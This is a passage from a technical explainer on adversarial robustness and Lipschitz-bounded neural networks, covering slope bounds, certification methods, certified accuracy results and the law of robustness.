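Clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 percentage points. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent trade-off on CIFAR-10 comes from too little data, at least for this architecture, which overfits easily on small datasets. If robustness and accuracy were simply in conflict, one should have fallen as the other rose. Some trade-off remains for a fixed set of images. Raising the TRADES weight $\beta$ from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09. Raising it further lowered both.

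Sparse sampling matters here in a particular sense. Even 50 million images leave almost all of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space empty, so the benefit can't come from filling it. More likely, the generated images cover the data manifold more densely, and adversarial training then flattens the response around many more points on it. The quality of these points matters too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted formulas such as

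$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Less realistic images raise both $B$ and $E$, so beyond some point, adding more of them barely helps. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. They also predict that even reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of that time.

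Part of this ceiling comes from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network no longer clearly showed their original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different animal or vehicle. These aren't valid adversarial examples, which must keep their true class. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 judged the images, so the exact share of invalid ones is uncertain.

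### Away from the training data

Making a model robust near its training points can also improve its response in the gaps between them. In the four-point example, the minimum-norm fit dips to −9 because the steep lines through the close pairs continue into the gap. If training also forces the curve to be flat at all four points, the fit with the least bending stays at 0 across the gap and at 1 past the outermost points, where the original fit climbed to 41 at $x = 0$. The curve is steeper within each pair, but the steep sections no longer extend beyond the pairs.

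Flattening the response near the training data can also make it steeper in the gaps between data. Suppose a network has to output −1 on one cluster of data and 1 on another, a distance of 1 away. A straight line between them has slope 2. If the response has to be flat within 0.4 of each cluster, the whole change has to happen in the remaining 0.2, so the slope must reach at least 10. This may suit a classifier, since it keeps the boundary far from both clusters. But if the network predicts a physical quantity, a gradual change becomes a sudden one where there are no data to check it.

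The limit that Lunk and colleagues derive points to the same weakness. It weights the slope by the density of the data, so it barely penalizes steepness where examples are rare, and the preference for small weights has to limit steepness there. Their theorem requires some data everywhere, so it does not cover regions with no data.

More robust networks respond differently to inputs far from any photograph, as the noise images of Salvatore and colleagues showed, but a good response there isn't guaranteed. ReLU networks become more confident far from their training data because of their architecture, so adversarial training doesn't remove this effect. A flat response can also go in the wrong direction. For example, a credit score that falls gradually as income rises can pass every test for small perturbations.

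## Measuring and limiting a network's slope

A network trained to be flat near its data may still be steep elsewhere, and a failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail. A guarantee requires an upper limit on the slope over a whole region. We can compute such a limit for a trained network, or design the network so that its slope can't exceed a chosen limit.

### Bounds from above and below

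A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are on, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among its linear pieces. Each piece corresponds to a combination of on and off units, and 100 hidden units have $2^{100}$ combinations, though many never occur. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so an algorithm that is fast on all of them is unlikely to exist. With three layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

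In practice, people bound the constant from both sides. The slope at any sampled input is a lower bound, but sampling can miss a steep region. The earlier network $a$ has slope 1000 between 0 and 0.001 and is flat elsewhere. If we measure its slope at 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, there is a 61% chance that every measurement is zero.

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' largest singular values:

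$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \leq \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \|W^{(\ell)}\|_2.$$

A network for the absolute value shows how this overstates the slope:

$$|x| = \rho(x) + \rho(-x), \qquad W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is their product, 2, but the true constant is 1. The bound is too high because it covers the case where both hidden units are active at once, and one of them is always off. Multiplying one of the first unit's two weights by 1000 and dividing the other by 1000, as in the earlier two-weight network, raises the bound to about 1000 without changing the function.

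*ExLipBaB* computes exact Lipschitz constants for small networks trained on data from $|x|$. For most of the ReLU networks, the true constant was very close to 1, but the product was on average almost three times as large.

The product of the layers' largest singular values overestimates a network's Lipschitz constant, and the error grows quickly with depth. In a wide random ReLU network with the usual starting weights, each square weight matrix has a largest singular value of about 2.8, so going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies the product by about $5 \times 10^{44}$. Dirksen and colleagues showed that the true constant rises only 2.4-fold in networks without biases.

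The lower bound on a network's slope can be more informative than the upper bound. When *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) compared networks of different sizes, the lower bound from sampled Jacobians agreed well with their robust accuracy. But it can't guarantee robustness, because the network may be steeper at inputs that weren't sampled.

### Tighter bounds over small regions

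Better upper bounds use the fact that a ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1. In the network for $|x|$, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two units' slopes between a pair of inputs. The network's slope between those inputs is $s_1 - s_2$, which is between $-1$ and $1$. For larger networks, the LipSDP method turns such constraints into a semidefinite program, a standard kind of optimization problem, but solving it becomes very slow for deep networks.

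*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits this program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so computation grows only linearly with depth. It also restricts the bound to a ball around one input, which narrows the range of possible slopes. For example, if a ReLU's input is 3 at the center of the ball and changes by at most 1 within it, the unit stays on throughout and its slope is exactly 1. If every unit stays either on or off throughout the ball, the network is linear there and its Jacobian gives the exact Lipschitz constant.

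They tested this on a randomly generated network with 5 inputs and 30 layers. The product bound was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, while the slope at the center of the ball was 0.0015. As they shrank the ball's radius from 5 to 1/3125, their two tighter variants approached 0.0015. Part of the improvement comes from bounding the slope over a smaller region, since the product bound covers the whole input space.

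They also compared two MNIST networks with at least 98% accuracy, one of them trained with a Jacobian penalty. The penalized network had smaller local bounds, and attacks on it succeeded less often at every perturbation size tested. Its local bounds guaranteed stable predictions over distances on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product bound.

Verification tools such as Marabou can check a region without computing a slope. They treat the network as a system of constraints and either find an input in the region with a different predicted class or prove that there is none. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's SafeSCAD project on shared-control driving, Grese and Pasareanu use such a tool to find "safe regions" around the data. An algorithm first groups the examples into clusters that each contain a single label. The tool then finds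 a radius around each cluster's center within which the network always predicts the same label. While the network is in use, a safety controller can check whether a new input falls inside one of these regions and trust the prediction less if it doesn't.

The same tools can be used to rule out just the most dangerous mistake rather than every mistake. For a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, they can prove that no input near a given fast one is labeled "slow". They can also test one feature at a time, checking increases and decreases separately.

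Safe regions help with sparse data because they show where the network's behavior has not been verified. But a region can include areas without examples, where the proof establishes only that the label stays the same, so the label could still be wrong.

### Networks that cannot be steep

If no layer has a slope above 1, neither does the network. One way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value whenever that value exceeds 1. The division also shrinks all the other directions. If the singular values are 10 and 1, they become 1 and 0.1, and after ten such layers the weaker direction has shrunk by a factor of $10^{10}$. Batch normalization can undo the limit because it rescales the signal again.

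Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe several ways to obtain them. A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but usually leaves them slightly off, so it guarantees no exact limit. Another method computes the weights from unrestricted numbers $\theta$ by the formula

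$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top),$$

which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. For a 2-by-2 matrix, this is a rotation by the angle $\theta_{21} - \theta_{12}$.

With ReLU, limits on the layers rule out some functions that are not steep at all. Take one input and one hidden layer, with input weights $w$ and output weights $a$ of length at most 1. Each hidden unit changes the slope by $|a_i w_i|$ at its kink, so the total change is at most

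$$\sum_i |a_i|\,|w_i| \;\leq\; \|a\|_2\,\|w\|_2 \;\leq\; 1.$$

The slope of $|x|$ changes by 2, from −1 to 1. The closest V-shaped function this network can produce is $|x|/2$. *ExLipBaB* cites a proof by Huster and colleagues that a ReLU network of any depth can't learn $|x|$ if its layerwise bound is below 2.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, replace ReLU with *GroupSort*, a sorting activation like the one in Kitouni and colleagues' monotonic networks. It divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value and then the smaller one. This produces $|x|$ without exceeding the limit:

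$$x \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ -x \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} |x| \\ -|x| \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{|x|}{\sqrt2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{|x|}{\sqrt2} = |x|.$$

Both weight matrices have a largest singular value of 1. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it discards none of the signal, whereas ReLU sets part of it to zero.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function within the slope limit, provided each layer's limit is on the sum of absolute weights into each unit. They left open whether this also holds when the limit is on each layer's largest singular value, but found no counterexample in their experiments.

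ReLU also works if the layer has a shortcut. For instance, $x + 2\rho(-x) = |x|$, and a layer of this form never stretches distances. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks built from such layers can approximate any single-output function whose slope is at most 1.

### From slope and margin to a certificate

With a proven slope limit, the earlier bound of margin divided by slope becomes a *certificate*, a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the decision. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of all the scores together. Subtracting one score from another means multiplying the scores by a vector with one entry of 1 and one of −1, which has length $\sqrt2$. The slope of the difference is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,L$, and the decision is safe as long as

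$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Certification takes one pass through the network. With $L = 1$, certifying a perturbation size of 36/255, or about 0.14, requires a margin of at least 0.2.

Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a slope-limited network, a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify that the classification won't change within a distance of about 0.24.

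Since scaling down the scores can satisfy any slope limit without changing a decision, training also has to produce large margins. One loss that does this is

$$\max\big\{0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon - m_y(x)\big\},$$

where $m_y$ is the lead of the correct class. The loss is zero only if the prediction is correct and has a certificate of size $\varepsilon$.

*Certified accuracy* counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions are certified, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. *LiST* (2026) explains that this gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

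Software errors can invalidate a certificate. A common method for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certificate too large. If the estimate is 10% too low in each of 20 layers, the certificate is about eight times too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust to perturbations up to size 1.58 on 98.42% of MNIST test images, even though the researchers found adversarial examples within that distance.

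*Randomized smoothing* avoids the need to design a special network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and takes a majority vote. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under this noise, the certificate is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is 0.64. Averaging over the noise limits the slope, whatever the original network looks like. But each prediction requires many runs, and because they only estimate the probabilities, the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

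### The best certified accuracies

The strongest recent results without randomness come from two designs built on orthogonal matrices. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet, a convolutional network, in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions in *LipNeXt* with shifts that move some features to neighboring positions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Averaging neighboring pixels, for example, doesn't preserve distances because it erases a checkerboard pattern. Their training method rotates the orthogonal matrices in small steps, which made networks with billions of weights practical.

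The table gives certified accuracy by Euclidean perturbation size. Training included generated images in every case except LipNeXt on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
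| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |
| | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |

A separate LipNeXt network for ImageNet reached 22.4% certified accuracy at the much larger perturbation size of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Making the network larger still seems to help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making it four times as wide raised certified accuracy at perturbation size 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

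These certified accuracies are well below the accuracies measured under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network keeps 87.28% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5, while LipNeXt has certificates for 55.8% of images at size 0.42. Some of this difference probably comes from cautious proofs and some from the networks themselves, because a strict slope limit makes large margins harder to learn.

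BRONet's results hint that the proofs may understate its robustness. Trained without generated images, it kept 68.8% accuracy under attacks that changed each input value by up to 2/255. Such changes have a Euclidean length of at most 111/255, but the network's robustness to changes of length 108/255 was proven for only 42.5% of images. The proofs also cover other changes of the same length, so the comparison isn't exact.

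Euclidean certificates are of little use against an attacker who may change every value by 8/255. Other methods certify that case directly, and the best in the comparison by Lai and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 35.3%. Those networks classified only about half of unaltered images correctly.

### Transformers with a slope limit

Standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so a slope-limited transformer needs a different design. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, scale the attention scores down further than usual, remove layer normalization and cap the weights after every training step. They also change the residual connections, because an ordinary block $x + r(x)$ can double the slope even if $r$ has slope 1. With $N$ layers, they use the weighted average

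$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,r(x),$$

which has a slope of at most 1 if $r$ does.

A small transformer with a slope bound below 2 predicted characters in Shakespeare's works with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a larger baseline's, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary one, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the limits on the weights until the bound reached $10^{264}$ and train on four times as much text.

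A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a certificate, but the network may be much less steep than that. The bound multiplies together the worst case for each layer, and the network seems to operate far from these worst cases. On a large batch of text, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The network's true maximum slope is unknown, so the experiment doesn't settle whether good language models have to be steep or whether this way of bounding their slope is too crude.

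The group also tested robustness directly, but only on small image classifiers. Two networks had about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew. Brau and colleagues know of no certificates for transformers as large as those for convolutional networks.

### The law of robustness

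A slope limit can also conflict with fitting the data, especially if the labels are noisy. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions must satisfy, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the labels are random, 1 or −1. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so it must be far from at least one of the two labels almost everywhere. The chance that it comes close to that label at a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the $n$ examples have that label, so the chance of fitting them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, leaving out constants. Among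 $N$ such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

$$N\,e^{-nd/L^2}.$$

A model with $p$ parameters of limited size and precision can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, the product $nd$ is about 47 million. Leaving out constants, the law gives

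$$\sqrt{\frac{47{,}040{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 6.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{47{,}040{,}000}{47{,}000{,}000}} \approx 1.0$$

for one million and 47 million parameters. With only 60,000 parameters, one per image, it gives 28. These slopes are for inputs scaled to a length of around 1. If the images are ten times as long, the slopes are a tenth as large.

The law is close to the best possible. A function that places a smooth bump of the right height on every training point fits all the labels with a moderate slope. It needs $d$ numbers for each bump's position and one for its height, or $n(d+1)$ in total.

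The theorem assumes noisy labels and a training error below the noise level, whereas Dirksen and colleagues describe it as assuming an exact fit. The law need not apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. The theorem also assumes that the weights are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, the property that functions with a limited slope are nearly constant over most of the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

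Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension instead of $d$. For MNIST, they estimate it at 15 to 150, which means a robust network would need one to ten million parameters. In an earlier experiment, networks became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt network has 2 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call their discussion "highly speculative".

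The law concerns only the function's slope at its steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the noise while its average squared slope over the data distribution is exponentially small. New inputs may then almost never fall where the function is steep.

Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions:

- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear activations, at the cost of one logarithmic factor. When each kink lies in a different place, no other unit can cancel it, so a limited slope also limits every kink. With three layers, Bubeck and Sellke had already found networks with huge weights that violate the law.
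- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop isoperimetry and obtain a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for any data in a bounded region. For MNIST, $60{,}000^{1/784}$ is only 1.01, so little of the law remains without assumptions about the data.
- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the law to networks with several outputs and to some data in which successive examples depend on each other. For a mixture of distributions, the result depends on an average over the components instead of the worst one.
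- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version for classifiers. To fit the data and remain stable, they too need on the order of $nd$ parameters.

Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues finding that models with random features and only the last layer trained stay fragile at any size. Vardi and colleagues found that gradient descent can be biased toward a fragile solution even when the same architecture allows a robust one.

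### What a slope limit leaves open

A slope limit of $L$ bounds the prediction in a gap in the data but doesn't make it correct. At distance $r$ from the nearest training point, the prediction can differ from the one at that point by up to $Lr$. In the four-point example, a limit of 1 rules out the spike to −9. It also prevents the network from fitting either close pair, because the points in each pair are labeled 1 and 0 but are only 0.01 apart. The best fit gives values of about 0.5 at all four points, and in the middle of the gap it can lie anywhere from 0.405 to 0.585. Every prediction in that range is wrong if the labels of 1 were noise and the true value is 0, and the fit misses the jumps between 0 and 1 if they were real.

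A certificate also covers only changes that are small in the chosen distance, and some changes that are large in that distance hardly affect what an image shows. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, far beyond the certificates in the table. The 5-by-5 images of lines show that larger certificates would not solve this. Moving a vertical line one column to the side changes ten pixels from black to white or back, a distance of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The middle vertical line is only 2.8 from the middle horizontal one, so a network with a certificate large enough to cover the shift would have to give both lines the same class.

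Other distance measures can help. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits instead of measuring a length. But a single edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.
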